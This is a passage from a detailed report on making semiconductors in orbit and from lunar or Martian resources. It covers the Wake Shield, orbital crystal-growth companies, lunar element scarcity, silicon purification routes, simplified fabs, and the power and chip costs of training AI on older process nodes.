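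A good vacuum also helps by keeping stray molecules out of the film. Air at sea level has a pressure of 760 torr. At a millionth of a torr, enough molecules hit a surface each second to cover it with a complete layer if they all stuck. A typical high-purity film grows by about one layer of atoms a second, so at that pressure it could trap as much contamination as semiconductor. At 10⁻¹⁰ torr, which good growth chambers on Earth reach, at most about one stray molecule arrives for every 10,000 atoms of film, and most of those bounce off.

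The natural vacuum in low Earth orbit is not that good. At the heights where the Space Shuttle flew, it is around 10⁻⁸ torr, and much of the remaining gas is single oxygen atoms, which attack many materials. Researchers at the University of Houston avoided both problems with the Wake Shield Facility, a stainless-steel disc 3.7 metres across that the Shuttle carried into orbit. The disc travelled face-on, several times faster than the surrounding gas molecules move, so it swept them aside and few could reach its back. The researchers grew their films in the wake behind the disc.

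The Wake Shield flew three times. On the first flight, in February 1994, hardware faults kept it attached to the Shuttle's robotic arm. It flew free in September 1995 and again in November 1996, when it made seven films in about three days. The University of Houston reports that the first two flights produced gallium arsenide and aluminium gallium arsenide films of record purity. Electrons move faster through gallium arsenide than through silicon, and it can emit light, so manufacturers use it in lasers, radio chips and solar cells. The third flight grew material for such devices.

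The Wake Shield's designers expected the pressure behind the disc to be a million times lower than in the surrounding gas, but measurements from the flights showed it was only about a hundred times lower. At roughly 10⁻¹⁰ torr, the vacuum was about as good as in a chamber on the ground. However, gas given off by the Wake Shield's hot equipment escaped into space, whereas in a chamber it bounces off the walls until a pump removes it. This may explain why the films were pure.

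The first Wake Shield cost less than $15 million and took under five years to build. The university planned to send samples from a fourth flight to industry, and eventually to run a fleet of such spacecraft serviced at the space station. NASA's funding ran out at the end of 1997. The company Spacehab took over the marketing in 1998 and hoped to fly again in late 2001, but the fourth flight never took place.

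### How often were the space-grown crystals better?

*A meta-analysis of semiconductor materials fabricated in microgravity* (Wilkinson, Brewer and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest count of semiconductor experiments. It covers reports on 160 crystals grown in orbit between 1973 and 2016, 130 from a melt and only 11 from vapour. For 140 of the crystals, the original researchers had compared at least one property with that of a similar crystal grown on Earth.

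| Property compared | Crystals with data | Better in orbit | Worse or not improved | Same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 46 | 26 (57%) | 18 | 2 |
| Uniformity | 89 | 74 (83%) | 15 | 0 |
| Structure | 99 | 84 (85%) | 14 | 1 |
| Performance | 41 | 34 (83%) | 3 | 4 |

Of the 140 crystals, 86 percent improved in at least one respect. Electronics360 reported that 86 percent were larger, more uniform and better performing, which is a much stronger claim than the data support. The headline figure is also generous, because the crystals have data on about two properties each. If every comparison had an even chance of showing an improvement, around 70 percent of the crystals would still have improved in at least one respect.

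The separate rows are better evidence. Improvement rates of 83 to 85 percent are well above chance, and the theory predicts benefits in uniformity and structure. Floating-zone growth, which holds a molten band between two solid rods without a container, improved only slightly more than half the time. That also makes sense, because the band has a large exposed surface and surface tension can keep it moving.

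Still, the 160 reports are not a fair sample. Researchers are more likely to publish a success than a failure, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge, and each team decided for itself what counted as an improvement. A crystal grown in orbit might have fewer defects than its counterpart on Earth and still be worse than the best one a manufacturer could buy. The count is good evidence that microgravity often helps, but it can't show that the benefit would cover the cost of a launch.

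China has gone furthest in turning space-grown crystals into chips. *The New Space Race*, a brief from the Office of Rep. DelBene in the US Congress, credits China with the first integrated circuits made from crystals grown in space, which were returned on a recoverable satellite in 1996. Chinese researchers used the material, gallium arsenide, to make devices including lasers, transistors and microwave circuits, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. One team wrote in 2001 that its switching circuits on space-grown material beat the best it had previously made from wafers grown on Earth, but it did not compare them with the best circuits in the industry. The researchers built the circuits on the ground, using crystals grown in orbit.

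Researchers favor some crystals for growth in orbit because gravity makes them particularly hard to grow on Earth. One is indium gallium antimonide, which is used to detect infrared light. Its ingredients differ in density, so gravity tends to separate them in the melt. In *npj Microgravity*, Inatomi, Sakata and colleagues (2015) compared samples from the International Space Station with samples from the ground. A Chinese team also grew a uniform crystal of the material on the SJ-10 satellite.

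DelBene's office describes two projects on Tiangong, China's space station. One is work on a niobium-silicon alloy, a structural metal for military and high-end manufacturing uses. The other is large-scale testing of chips to see how processors perform in space. Neither project made a semiconductor.

### United Semiconductors

United Semiconductors has the most advanced commercial programme, at least in terms of crystals grown. It is a small company in Los Alamitos, California, that supplies semiconductor wafers to the US defence sector. Its first payload for the International Space Station launched on 4 November 2024, according to RPI's *Partha Dutta leading crystal growth project in space* (2024). The payload used a NASA furnace called SUBSA, which melts and refreezes samples inside sealed tubes. NASA's *The Benefits of Semiconductor Manufacturing in Low Earth Orbit* shows an astronaut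 swapping the tubes by hand inside a glovebox.

The product was a composite of a semiconductor with streaks of a semimetal, which conducts better than a semiconductor but less well than an ordinary metal. The material can be used in sensors for magnetic and electric fields. According to NASA's *SUBSA-InSPA-SSCug* (2025), a caption to a microscope image of one of the wafers, the even pattern of the streaks improves performance and raises the yield of working sensors.

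In August, United Semiconductors (2026) reported that the four ingots grown on the mission gave about twice the device performance and ten times the yield of material from Earth. The announcement gives neither the measurements behind these figures nor the number of devices tested, and four ingots is a small sample. But the result fits the physics, and NASA was convinced enough to award the company a second contract, this time to make larger crystals more quickly.

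The company wants to go from half-inch crystals to eight-inch ones. This will be difficult because, if the temperature difference stays the same, making everything 16 times larger raises the Rayleigh number about 4,000-fold. An eight-inch crystal in orbit would have a Rayleigh number about 240 times lower than a half-inch crystal on Earth, compared with a million times lower for a half-inch crystal in orbit. Chipmakers on Earth already grow silicon crystals nearly 12 inches across.

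United Semiconductors needs other companies to fly its equipment and bring back what it makes. Its partners on the space station include Redwire, an American space-hardware firm, which it lists in a group that handles payload development, integration and transport. O'Neill (2025) reports in *United Semiconductors and Varda Space Industries Explore New Frontiers* that a second experiment went to the station in late 2025. In March 2026, United Semiconductors reserved space on Starlab, a commercial station still in development. According to Starlab (2026), external platforms would also give the company access to vacuum, which could reduce defects at some stages and make it safer to handle hazardous materials.

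It has also signed an agreement for several flights with Varda, a California company whose small uncrewed capsules make materials in orbit and return them to Earth. The capsules don't have to wait for a slot on the station, and no astronaut has to work near hot or toxic chemicals. So far, though, Varda's own product is medicine. *Varda Grows Crystals of Potential Cancer Drug Aboard Orbiting Capsule*, published by EconoTimes in November 2026, reported that the company's three orbiting capsules were growing drug crystals and testing heat protection and navigation for re-entry.

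### Space Forge

Space Forge launched its suitcase-sized satellite ForgeStar-1 in June 2025. On 31 December, Space Forge (2025) announced that the satellite had generated a plasma, a first for a commercial spacecraft of this kind. By March 2026 it had generated plasma more than 100 times, according to Space Forge's *ForgeStar-1* (2026). The European Space Agency says it supported the project with a €2 million contract.

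Plasma is useful because it breaks gas molecules into fragments that react easily. Makers of synthetic diamond on Earth, for example, use it to split methane, and the carbon then settles on a seed crystal. Space Forge wants to grow diamond, silicon carbide, gallium nitride and aluminium nitride this way. These materials can handle higher voltages and temperatures than silicon, which makes them valuable in power converters and radio equipment.

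But a plasma is only one of the conditions for growing a crystal, and the March update does not mention a crystal. Reports that ForgeStar-1 returned finished chips are wrong. Space Forge announced that the mission would end in a "controlled demise", meaning the satellite would burn up in the atmosphere. Electronics360 reported in May 2026 that the company expects to bring back its first material on its next mission, in 2027 at the earliest.

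Without a crystal to measure, the claims about quality remain untested. Space Forge says that space can enable crystals "several orders of magnitude cleaner" than those from Earth. The defence and space company Kratos says in an overview that the plasma demonstration confirmed conditions for growth up to 4,000 times purer. The near absence of nitrogen in orbit, one of the advantages Space Forge cites, should help with diamond and silicon carbide, in which nitrogen is a common impurity. It does not help with gallium nitride or aluminium nitride, which contain nitrogen, so a satellite that grows them has to carry its own supply.

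According to Kratos, the payload on ForgeStar-1 was a small prototype with a furnace that reaches 1,000°C. The next satellite should carry a larger version and use an unfolding heat shield to land, so the company can refurbish and reuse it.

Western does not expect to manufacture large quantities in orbit, because doing so is unlikely to make economic sense any time soon. He wants to make seed crystals there and grow them further on Earth, where he says one kilogram could become tons of material. This makes sense for structure, because a growing crystal copies the arrangement of atoms in its seed, including many of the flaws. But a very pure seed wouldn't by itself produce a very pure crystal, because the purity of the new material would depend on the reactor on Earth. Western accepts that quality would decline gradually, but thinks the advantage would last for several generations of growth.

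In August 2026 Space Forge signed a research agreement with Texas A&M, the first step towards a processing site on the ground in the US, according to Semiconductor Today's *Space Forge selects Texas A&M University System as manufacturing base*. In September a marketplace run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, rated the company's technology "awardable", according to Compound Semiconductor's *Space Forge assessed 'awardable' for DARPA marketplace*. The rating makes it easier for government buyers to order from Space Forge but does not commit them to buy anything.

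### Besxar

Besxar, a start-up in Washington, DC, is more interested in vacuum than in weightlessness. It puts wafers in canisters attached to the first stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9, the part of the rocket that lands within minutes. On 5 July 2026, two canisters reached an altitude of about 71 miles (114 kilometres) and came back intact, according to Semiconductor Today's *Besxar completes inaugural flight with SpaceX*. Their samples included gallium nitride, silicon, sapphire and gallium arsenide. Besxar's engineers found no cracks, warping or visible damage, although one canister had trouble recording its data. Two universities are still analysing their samples.

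Nexithon Technologies' *Besxar's Orbital Bet* (2026) says the flight "manufactured nothing". The flight was meant to test whether a canister could let vacuum in, keep dirt out and protect the wafers.

Making anything useful on this kind of flight would be difficult. The whole trip lasted about 11 minutes, and an object that peaks at 114 kilometres spends less than two minutes above 100. In that time, a film growing at one micrometre an hour, a common rate for high-purity work, would become about 30 nanometres thick. The vacuum is also poor. In a standard atmospheric model, the pressure at 114 kilometres is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ torr, about 300,000 times higher than in a good growth chamber on Earth.

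Besxar has eleven more of these suborbital flights under contract, and Payload's *Besxar Flies Suborbital Semiconductor Demo* says the second should launch before the end of 2026. The company plans to fly its canisters on vehicles such as Starship for longer missions, which would give it enough time in space. It would probably still need something like the Wake Shield, or a much higher orbit, to get a better vacuum than a chamber on Earth offers.

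### How close is this to making chips?

All of these projects involve early steps in chipmaking, when manufacturers grow a crystal, slice it into wafers and deposit the first films.

| Project | Result in orbit or on a suborbital flight | Related step in chipmaking | Intended use of the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wake Shield, 1994–1996 | Thin films | Deposition | Research, then samples for industry on Earth |
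| China's recoverable satellites | Crystals | Growing crystals for wafers | Research, including circuits built on Earth |
| United Semiconductors, since 2024 | Four ingots on the first mission | Growing crystals for wafers | Sensors and other devices built on Earth |
| Space Forge, since 2025 | Plasma | Preparation for growing crystals from gas | Seed crystals for further growth on Earth |
| Besxar, 2026 | Undamaged wafers, nothing made | Handling wafers | Wafers for sale on Earth |

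All the ingredients and equipment came from Earth. If the three companies succeeded, they would tie orbital manufacturing more closely to Earth, because their customers and finishing plants are there.

Better crystals would also do little for AI accelerators. Their processors are made of silicon, and manufacturers on Earth already grow silicon crystals that are large and pure enough. Compounds such as gallium nitride could reduce the electricity lost in a data centre's power supplies. United Semiconductors hopes its materials will eventually be used for some of the computing as well, but nobody has built a competitive AI processor from them, and such a processor would still need most of the later steps in a fab.

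A settlement with its own fab would have little reason to grow wafers early on. The small fab described earlier would use only about 430 kilograms of wafers a year, so one Starship could carry enough for two centuries. Wafers are much easier to stockpile than most other things a fab consumes.

A settlement would need experience with the later steps of chipmaking, which orbital projects have barely attempted. Kratos says lithography, etching and layering in space "may come later". Some steps should transfer fairly easily. Plasma etching, for example, already happens in a vacuum chamber. Cleaning would need new equipment, because in weightlessness rinse water does not drain off a wafer and bubbles cling to it. Purdue University plans to send five people on a Virgin Galactic flight in 2027 to demonstrate part of chip manufacturing, but they will have only about three minutes of microgravity.

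NASA has paid for compact machines that print circuits, sensors and energy-storage parts in microgravity, according to *In-Space Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an unofficial summary of the agency's projects. The summary does not report a working part printed in orbit. Printed lines are usually at least ten micrometres wide, nearly a thousand times wider than the finest lines from a standard EUV machine. A settlement might use such a printer to replace a sensor or a simple circuit board, but not an AI accelerator.

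## Could chips be made from lunar or Martian materials?

Silicon, the main ingredient of a chip, makes up about a fifth of the soil on both the Moon and Mars. But most of what a fab consumes is acids, solvents and gases that don't end up in the chip, and several of the elements in these are very scarce on the Moon.

### What the ground contains

Most of the lunar figures below come from *Lunar Resources* (Crawford, 2014), a review based largely on samples that astronauts and Soviet probes brought back. The Martian soil figures are typical values from landers and rovers.

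| Material | Use in a fab | Moon | Mars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon | Wafers | About 20% of soil | About 20% of soil |
| Aluminium | Older chip wiring, cables, structures | 10–18% of highland soil | About 5% of soil |
| Copper | Newer chip wiring | About 10 parts per million | Traces, possibly ores |
| Hydrogen | Water, acids, EUV light sources | 46 parts per million; ice near the poles | Ice and water-bearing minerals |
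| Carbon | Photoresist, solvents, plastics | 124 parts per million | Air is about 95% carbon dioxide |
| Nitrogen | Keeping air and moisture off wafers | 81 parts per million | 2.7% of the air |
| Argon | Crystal growth, plasma | 1 part per million or less | 1.6% of the air |
| Fluorine | Etching and cleaning | 70 parts per million | Traces |
| Chlorine | Purifying silicon, etching | 30 parts per million | About 0.5% of soil |
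| Sulphur | Sulphuric acid | 715 parts per million | 2–3% of soil |
| Phosphorus | Doping | 0.1–0.3% in some rocks | About 0.4% of soil |

The scarce elements that stay in the chip hardly matter, because a chip contains so little of them. The small fab described earlier makes 100,000 H100-sized chips a year from about 3,400 wafers. If each wafer had ten heavy doses of phosphorus, the year's output would contain about a gram of it. The copper wiring would weigh around five kilograms, so a settlement could bring a century's supply of both elements in a few crates.

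The same fab would use about 70 tonnes of process chemicals a year, and for these, having an element present is very different from having a usable supply of it. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026), a review of extraction methods, treats extraction and purification as a separate stage because resources in space usually occur as traces in large amounts of soil. On Earth, hot water and living things concentrated many elements into ores. Crawford points out that neither process can have operated on the Moon. Cooling molten rock may have left layered deposits there, but how many ores the Moon has is still largely unknown.

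If the fab needed one tonne of fluorine a year from ordinary lunar soil, the settlement would have to dig up and heat about 8,600 cubic metres, since each holds about 116 grams. Crawford estimates that heating a cubic metre enough to drive off most of its trapped gases takes about a billion joules. Heating the full amount would require nearly 300 kilowatts running all year, and the fluorine would still have to be separated from the other gases. A tonne of fluorine shipped from Earth would take up 1 percent of a Starship's payload.

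Nitrogen is a bigger problem. A fab using 1,000 cubic metres of the gas an hour, a few percent of what a large fab uses, would need all the nitrogen in about 9,000 cubic metres of soil every hour, so it would have to recycle nearly all of the gas.

The lunar poles may be a better source of nitrogen than ordinary lunar soil. In 2009 NASA crashed part of a rocket into the permanently dark crater Cabeus and measured water ice at about 5.6 percent of the soil, give or take 2.9 percentage points. The plume also showed signs of ammonia, roughly 6 molecules for every 100 of water. If that is right, the soil at Cabeus has about thirty times as much nitrogen as ordinary lunar soil. But it is colder than −200°C, and nobody has tried to mine it.

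Mars has much better supplies of raw materials for a chemical plant than the Moon. Ellery and Muscatello (2020), in *Provisioning the Naked Astronaut with Bounty on Mars using Robotic Self-Replicators*, list carbon dioxide for plastics, widespread salt for hydrochloric acid, and sulphates for sulphuric acid. Because the air is so thin, a plant would have to process about three million cubic metres of it for each tonne of nitrogen, but this takes only ordinary compression and separation, and it also yields argon. Martian copper is probably confined to local ores, and Ellery and Muscatello assume that an early settlement could not easily reach it.

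Metallic asteroids could supply iron, nickel and platinum-group metals, perhaps more easily than the Moon, but they contain almost no aluminium or titanium. Carbon-rich asteroids could supply carbon, which is scarce on the Moon. The samples NASA brought back from the asteroid Bennu are more than 4 percent carbon. A lunar settlement that relied on asteroids would still depend on deliveries, though not necessarily from Earth.

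### Ellery's inventory

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has made the most thorough attempt to work out what could be built from lunar materials alone. His reasons are political as well as economic. *Lunar Demandite* (Ellery, 2022) argues that lunar settlers should do without Earth's supply chain as early as possible, because self-determination requires near self-sufficiency and an unequal relationship with Earth would lead to strife.

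Ellery divides a typical spacecraft into functions, assigns each a share of the mass, and looks for a lunar material that could perform it. Iron and aluminium serve as structural materials. Aluminium also replaces copper in wires, as could calcium, which conducts well for its weight and would not corrode in a vacuum. Glass fibre and ceramics provide insulation. Nickel-iron meteorites supply nickel and cobalt for magnets and motors, plus a little tungsten. He concludes that lunar materials can cover every major system of a spacecraft.

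The provisos matter more for chips than for spacecraft. Ellery notes that the Moon is short of copper, sodium and halogens such as fluorine and chlorine, so a plant would have to import some reagents and recycle them. One of his processes dissolves lunar rock in hydrochloric acid at 160°C and recovers the acid by heating the products. Another removes oxygen from metal oxides in molten calcium chloride and, according to *FFC process for deep ISRU*, needs only enough imported chlorine, carried as salt, to replace small losses. He leaves for later work the natural contaminants that would end up in each metal and the minor alloying ingredients that the Moon lacks. His metals are more than 99 percent pure, which is enough for a motor but not nearly pure enough for a transistor.

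The inventory contains no transistors. Electronics make up 12 percent of the spacecraft's mass, and Ellery fills that share with vacuum tubes made of nickel, tungsten, glass and an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy. A companion paper, *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* (2022), concludes that making transistors on the Moon is not feasible.

Vacuum tubes could control a pump or a digging machine, which is roughly what Ellery wants them for, but they are no substitute for an AI accelerator. Replacing the H100's 80 billion transistors with one-watt tubes would take 80 gigawatts. Ellery's inventory is therefore decent evidence that a settlement could make a lot of its own machinery, but also evidence against it making accelerators. However, Ellery is considering a lunar settlement that maintains everything from local resources. A settlement that imported tools and some chemicals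 would have more options.

### Silicon from soil

The method that makes silicon on Earth does not suit the Moon, because it uses at least 0.86 kilograms of carbon for each kilogram of silicon. That is all the carbon in about four cubic metres of lunar soil, whereas a single cubic metre contains over 300 kilograms of silicon. (On Mars, with carbon dioxide in the air, the ordinary method might work.)

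The leading alternative is molten regolith electrolysis. Regolith is the loose soil and broken rock that covers the Moon. A reactor melts it at around 1,600°C and passes an electric current through the melt to separate the oxygen from the elements bound to it. Iron comes out first, then silicon, then aluminium. The process needs no imported reagents, but the melt corrodes almost anything that touches it.

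Blue Origin, the rocket company owned by Jeff Bezos, has taken this furthest with a system called Blue Alchemist. According to Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Technology Powers Our Lunar Future* (2023), the company has been making solar cells and wire from simulated lunar soil since 2021. It purifies the silicon to more than 99.999 percent using only sunlight, and makes the cells' protective glass from by-products of the same reactor. In September 2025 (SatNews, 2025), Blue Origin announced that the system had passed its critical design review, the point at which engineers agree that a design is ready to build. According to Blue Origin's *Blue Alchemist Hits Major Milestone Toward Permanent and Sustainable Lunar Infrastructure*, the next step was an autonomous demonstration in a simulated lunar environment in 2026. Neither announcement gives the cells' efficiency or the amount of each impurity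 left in the silicon.

Other groups have reproduced parts of the chain:

| Group | Product | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA and Lunar Resources, late 2024 | Oxygen from 25 kg of simulated soil, in vacuum | Nine hours of electrolysis |
| Lunar Resources, for a proposed radio telescope | Aluminium, silicon, iron and oxygen | Laboratory scale |
| Maana Electric, Luxembourg | Silicon solar cells | Feedstock unclear |
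| University of Potsdam | Solar cells on glass melted from simulated soil | Only the glass is lunar |

The NASA test is the most informative about scale. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production* (Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.07 kilograms of oxygen an hour and a total of about 630 grams, around 6 percent of the oxygen in the soil loaded. If all of it had come from silicon dioxide, the reactor would have freed 550 grams of silicon. It must have freed less, because iron comes out first. *FarView* (2024), the proposal for the telescope, reports that Lunar Resources has also demonstrated a two-step route to high-purity aluminium.

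Maana Electric (2024) announced solar cells made from silicon "extracted from regolith" in its headline, but referred only to "low-value feedstock" in the text. The Potsdam cells reached 10 percent efficiency, according to Seed Daily, but their working layer is a perovskite, an imported compound that the researchers spread on the glass from solution. A German project described in *Moondust for Solar Power* aims to make the silicon layer itself from melted simulant.

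In *Generating and storing power on the moon using in situ resources*, Ellery (2021) doubts that silicon solar cells are the right choice, citing major difficulties in preparing the soil and making the cells. Ellery prefers to use lenses to focus sunlight onto devices that turn heat into electricity.

### From solar grade to chip grade

Solar cells tolerate far more impurity than chips do. The purity grades below are from *Naturally occurring 32Si and low-background silicon dark matter detectors* (2017), a physics paper that surveys how industry makes silicon.

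| Silicon | Purity | Foreign atoms per billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metallurgical grade | About 98% | 20,000,000 |
| Blue Alchemist, as announced | More than 99.999% | Under 10,000 |
| Solar grade | 99.9999% to 99.99999% | 1,000 to 100 |
| Chip grade | More than 99.9999999% | Under 1 |

If Blue Alchemist's silicon only just meets its announced purity of 99.999 percent, its impurity level would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 before it could be used for chips. A cubic centimetre of silicon has 5 × 10²² atoms, so at that purity up to 5 × 10¹⁷ of them are impurities. An ordinary chip wafer contains only about 10¹⁵ atoms of its dopant, boron, per cubic centimetre, so the impurities could outnumber the boron atoms by several hundred to one. Not all of the impurities would affect conduction equally, but nobody could design a reliable circuit on such a wafer.

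One way to clean silicon further is zone refining, which *Space Solar Power Review* (1988) considered for use in space. A heater melts a narrow band of a silicon rod and moves slowly along it. Freezing silicon rejects most impurities into the liquid, so the band sweeps them towards one end. After several passes, the concentration at the clean end is roughly

original concentration × *k*ⁿ

where *n* is the number of passes and *k* is the fraction of an impurity that the solid accepts from the liquid next to it. For iron, *k* is about 0.00001, so one pass removes nearly all of it. For boron it is 0.8, and ten passes still leave 11 percent. Zone refining therefore works well on the commonest metal contaminant in lunar soil and badly on one of the impurities that matter most to a chip. The *Space Solar Power Review* article also warns that silicon can pick up metals again by touching the tools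 that handle it.

Distillation works better, and Geoffrey Landis of NASA worked out a version for the Moon. In *Materials Refining for Solar Array Production on the Moon* (2005), he proposes bringing fluorine from Earth as potassium fluoride and splitting the salt with electricity at 676°C. The hot fluorine reacts with the soil, driving out the oxygen and turning the silicon into silicon tetrafluoride, a gas. The plant chills the gas to a liquid, distils it to remove traces of other metals, and breaks it down in a plasma to give solid silicon and fluorine. Reacting the leftover salts with potassium recovers the rest of the fluorine.

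Landis designed this process for solar cells, but chipmakers purify silicon on the same principle. Its weak point is fluorine loss. Fluorine has to displace all the oxygen in the soil, so about five kilograms of fluorine must circulate for every kilogram of silicon produced. If the plant lost 1 percent on each pass, it would need 50 grams of imported fluorine per kilogram of silicon. A few tonnes of fluoride salt could support a small fab's wafers for decades, if the pipes and seals survived hot fluorine that long.

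*Six Hypotheses for Accelerating the Lunar Economy* (2024) suggests using lunar silicon more ambitiously, to make wafers more than 400 millimetres across, on the theory that low gravity might help the crystals grow. Fabs have no tools for wafers that large, and the industry gave up on a 450-millimetre standard in the 2010s. Local wafers are also a low priority for a settlement because imported ones are easy to stockpile.

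### Simpler machines

Materials would be less of an obstacle if a settlement could use a much simpler fab. Several kinds exist, and some would work well on a small scale.

| Approach | Finest features | Speed | Main imports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single electron beam | 10 nanometres or less | Days per layer on a 300 mm wafer | Beam column, control chips, resist |
| Many electron beams | About 40 nanometres | About one layer an hour | Beam arrays, control chips, resist |
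| X-ray shadow printing | 70–100 nanometres | Tens of layers an hour | Masks, electron ring, aligners |
| Older optical line (28-nanometre node) | About 45 nanometres in one pass | Over 250 layers an hour | Lasers, lenses, masks, resist |
| Minimal fab | About 500 nanometres | About a minute per step on a tiny wafer | Tools, wafers, chemicals |
| Hobby fab | About 10,000 nanometres | A few chips at a time | Coated wafers, used lab equipment, chemicals |

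Laboratories routinely use an electron beam to draw patterns directly on the resist, without a mask or an EUV machine, and the beam can draw finer lines than EUV can. But a single beam draws only one spot at a time, which makes it slow. A typical resist needs around 100 microcoulombs of charge per square centimetre. If the pattern covers 30 percent of a 300-millimetre wafer, a strong beam of 100 nanoamps takes two and a half days to draw one layer, and a wafer of chips with 50 such layers takes four months. The finest beams take even longer because they carry less current.

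Using thousands of beams at once is faster. Mapper, a Dutch company, designed a machine with 65,000 beams to expose about one wafer an hour. The small fab, at 280 wafers a month and 50 layers each, would need about 20 such machines running continuously, which is not an unreasonable number. But Mapper went bankrupt in 2018 before any chipmaker adopted its machine for mass production, and ASML bought its patents. Making the beam arrays also requires chipmaking processes.

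From the 1980s, IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography, which shines X-rays with a wavelength of about one nanometre through a mask held just above the wafer. The blur at the edge of each shadow is roughly the square root of the wavelength times the gap, so a 10-micrometre gap gives about 100 nanometres. The mask has to carry the pattern at its actual size on a membrane a few micrometres thick. Chipmakers dropped the method as ordinary lithography kept improving. The American start-up Substrate revived the idea in 2025 with a compact particle accelerator as its light source, and said that it had printed features of about 12 nanometres. If its machines work in production, they would give a settlement a second possible supplier, though the settlement would still have to import the accelerator.

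The Japanese "minimal fab" uses wafers only 12.5 millimetres across. They travel between cabinet-sized tools in sealed capsules, so the fab does not need a cleanroom. Each wafer has 1/576 of the area of a standard 300-millimetre wafer and needs correspondingly little acid and water, which would help where every litre is imported. However, the wafer is too small to hold an H100, and with half-micrometre features it would fit perhaps two million transistors.

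At the simplest end of chipmaking, one skilled person can make a working circuit with simple tools, at about the level of Intel's first processor in 1971. Sam Zeloof, then an American student, made chips with 100 transistors each in his parents' garage in 2021. He used second-hand equipment, and wafers that a factory had already coated with the most difficult layers. At least one of his first 15 chips worked completely. Zeloof later co-founded Atomic Semi, which wants to build small, fast fabs.

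All these approaches simplify lithography more than the rest of the fab. A wafer patterned by an electron beam still has to go through deposition, etching, doping and cleaning dozens of times.

### Does free vacuum help?

Enthusiasts for lunar chipmaking often say that the Moon's natural vacuum would replace the cleanroom. The claim has some merit, because many chipmaking steps already happen in vacuum chambers, and the lunar surface at night has a better vacuum than most of those chambers. Dust also can't float without air, so a speck knocked off a shelf one metre high hits the floor in just over a second.

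But a cleanroom on Earth also uses moving air to carry particles away, and a vacuum can't do that. Lunar dust is sharp, picks up static charge and clings to whatever it touches. The average grain of lunar soil is about 60 micrometres across, and the finest are well under one micrometre. A settlement would need a sealed building to keep the soil out, so it would still have to build most of a cleanroom.

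Opening a process chamber to space would also lose the gases inside it. A fab on Earth can pump out used fluorine and hydrogen and dispose of them, but these would be among a lunar settlement's scarcest materials, so it would need pumps and traps to recover them.

Heat is a bigger problem. *Space Solar Power Review* (1980) listed waste heat among the main constraints on lunar processing, because there is no air or spare water to carry it off. The fab would have to circulate a coolant and radiate the heat away. A good radiator at room temperature sheds about 410 watts per square metre, so a 10-megawatt fab would need around 24,000 square metres, more than three football pitches. The temperature also has to be very steady. A 300-millimetre wafer expands by nearly 800 nanometres for each degree, so a change of a hundredth of a degree changes its width by several nanometres.

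Wet steps cannot be done in a vacuum because water boils and solvents evaporate. Chipmakers have dry substitutes for some of them, including plasma cleaning and resist deposited from vapour, but polishing and copper plating still need liquids. A lunar fab would therefore be a pressurised building with some vacuum tools, much like a fab on Earth, but it would need somewhat less pumping. Mars offers even less benefit because its atmosphere is too dense for most vacuum processes, though still too thin for people to breathe.

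### The price of an older node

A settlement could avoid EUV by making older chips and using more of them. Nvidia's own products give a first idea of the cost. The table assumes the same run as before, 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at 40 percent of theoretical speed:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × speed per chip × 0.4)

| | M40 (2015) | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node | 28 nanometres | 12 nanometres | 4 nanometres |
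| Speed, trillion operations a second | 7 | 125 | 1,000 |
| Power, watts | 250 | 300 | 700 |
| Trillion operations per joule | 0.028 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| Chips for the run | 14 million | 770,000 | 96,000 |
| Power for the run, megawatts | 3,400 | 230 | 68 |

Replacing H100s with V100s takes 8 times as many chips and 3.4 times the power. TSMC made the V100 without EUV, so the 12-nanometre generation is a plausible target for someone who can't get ASML's best machines. Replacing H100s with M40s takes over 140 times as many chips and 50 times the power, and nobody has used 14 million chips in one training run.

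However, the M40 understates how efficient 28-nanometre chips can be. It calculates with 32-bit numbers, while the other two use 16-bit, and it lacks their circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. On 8-bit whole numbers, Google's first TPU, also made at 28 nanometres, managed about 1.2 trillion operations per joule, against 2.8 trillion for the H100. That TPU could only run trained models, and it had far too little memory bandwidth to train a large one. But its efficiency shows that much of the gap comes from chip design, and a settlement would have today's designs to work from.

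The power savings TSMC has advertised for each generation since 28 nanometres multiply to a factor of between seven and twelve. A modern training chip design made at 28 nanometres might therefore use about ten times as much energy as the H100 for the same work. The training run would also need about ten times as many chips, because the M40 has only a seventh as many transistors per square millimetre as the H100 and older transistors switch more slowly. In total, the run would take about a million chips and 700 megawatts.

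At 30 good chips per wafer, making a million chips a year would take about 2,800 wafers a month, ten times as many as the small EUV fab needed. Chemical use would also rise about tenfold, to some 700 tonnes a year, minus whatever the simpler recipe saved. The extra 600 megawatts of power would be a greater burden. At the reactor mass used earlier, supplying it would take up to 90,000 tonnes of equipment, or 900 Starship landings. By comparison, 100,000 finished H100s in their servers would weigh 1,600 tonnes.

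Older chips therefore make sense only for a settlement that can make its own power supply, which is why Blue Alchemist matters here. Solar cells with 10 percent efficiency would produce 700 megawatts from about five square kilometres in full sun. Twice that area would also cover the two-week lunar night if the settlement could store the energy. A settlement with less power could accept a slower run, finishing in ten months with a tenth of the chips and a tenth of the electricity.

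### The first local chips

Solar cells would probably be the first semiconductor product of a lunar or Martian industry. They tolerate impure silicon, need no fine patterns, and supply electricity, which every other industry there would need. Simple power switches, sensors and small controllers could follow, made on minimal-fab equipment with imported wafers and chemicals. These chips would be useful for controlling equipment such as pumps and valves.

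A 28-nanometre line would come much later, because it needs optical machines almost as hard to reproduce as EUV ones, as well as memory to go with its processors. Until a settlement had such a line, its best chips would resemble a mid-1990s Pentium, which performed at most about 100 million operations a second on 10 watts. Finishing the 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month would take about a trillion of these chips and nearly three times as much electricity as the world generates in that time.

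## How far can an off-world industry grow while it imports chips?

A settlement that has to import its chips could still make most of its own machinery. An industry's closure is the share of its own parts, usually measured by mass, that it can make without imports. An industry with 95 percent closure imports 50 kilograms for every tonne of equipment it adds.

Although mass is the right measure for planning launches, it is a poor measure of dependence because a kilogram of girders counts as much as a kilogram of processors.

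### A hundred-tonne seed

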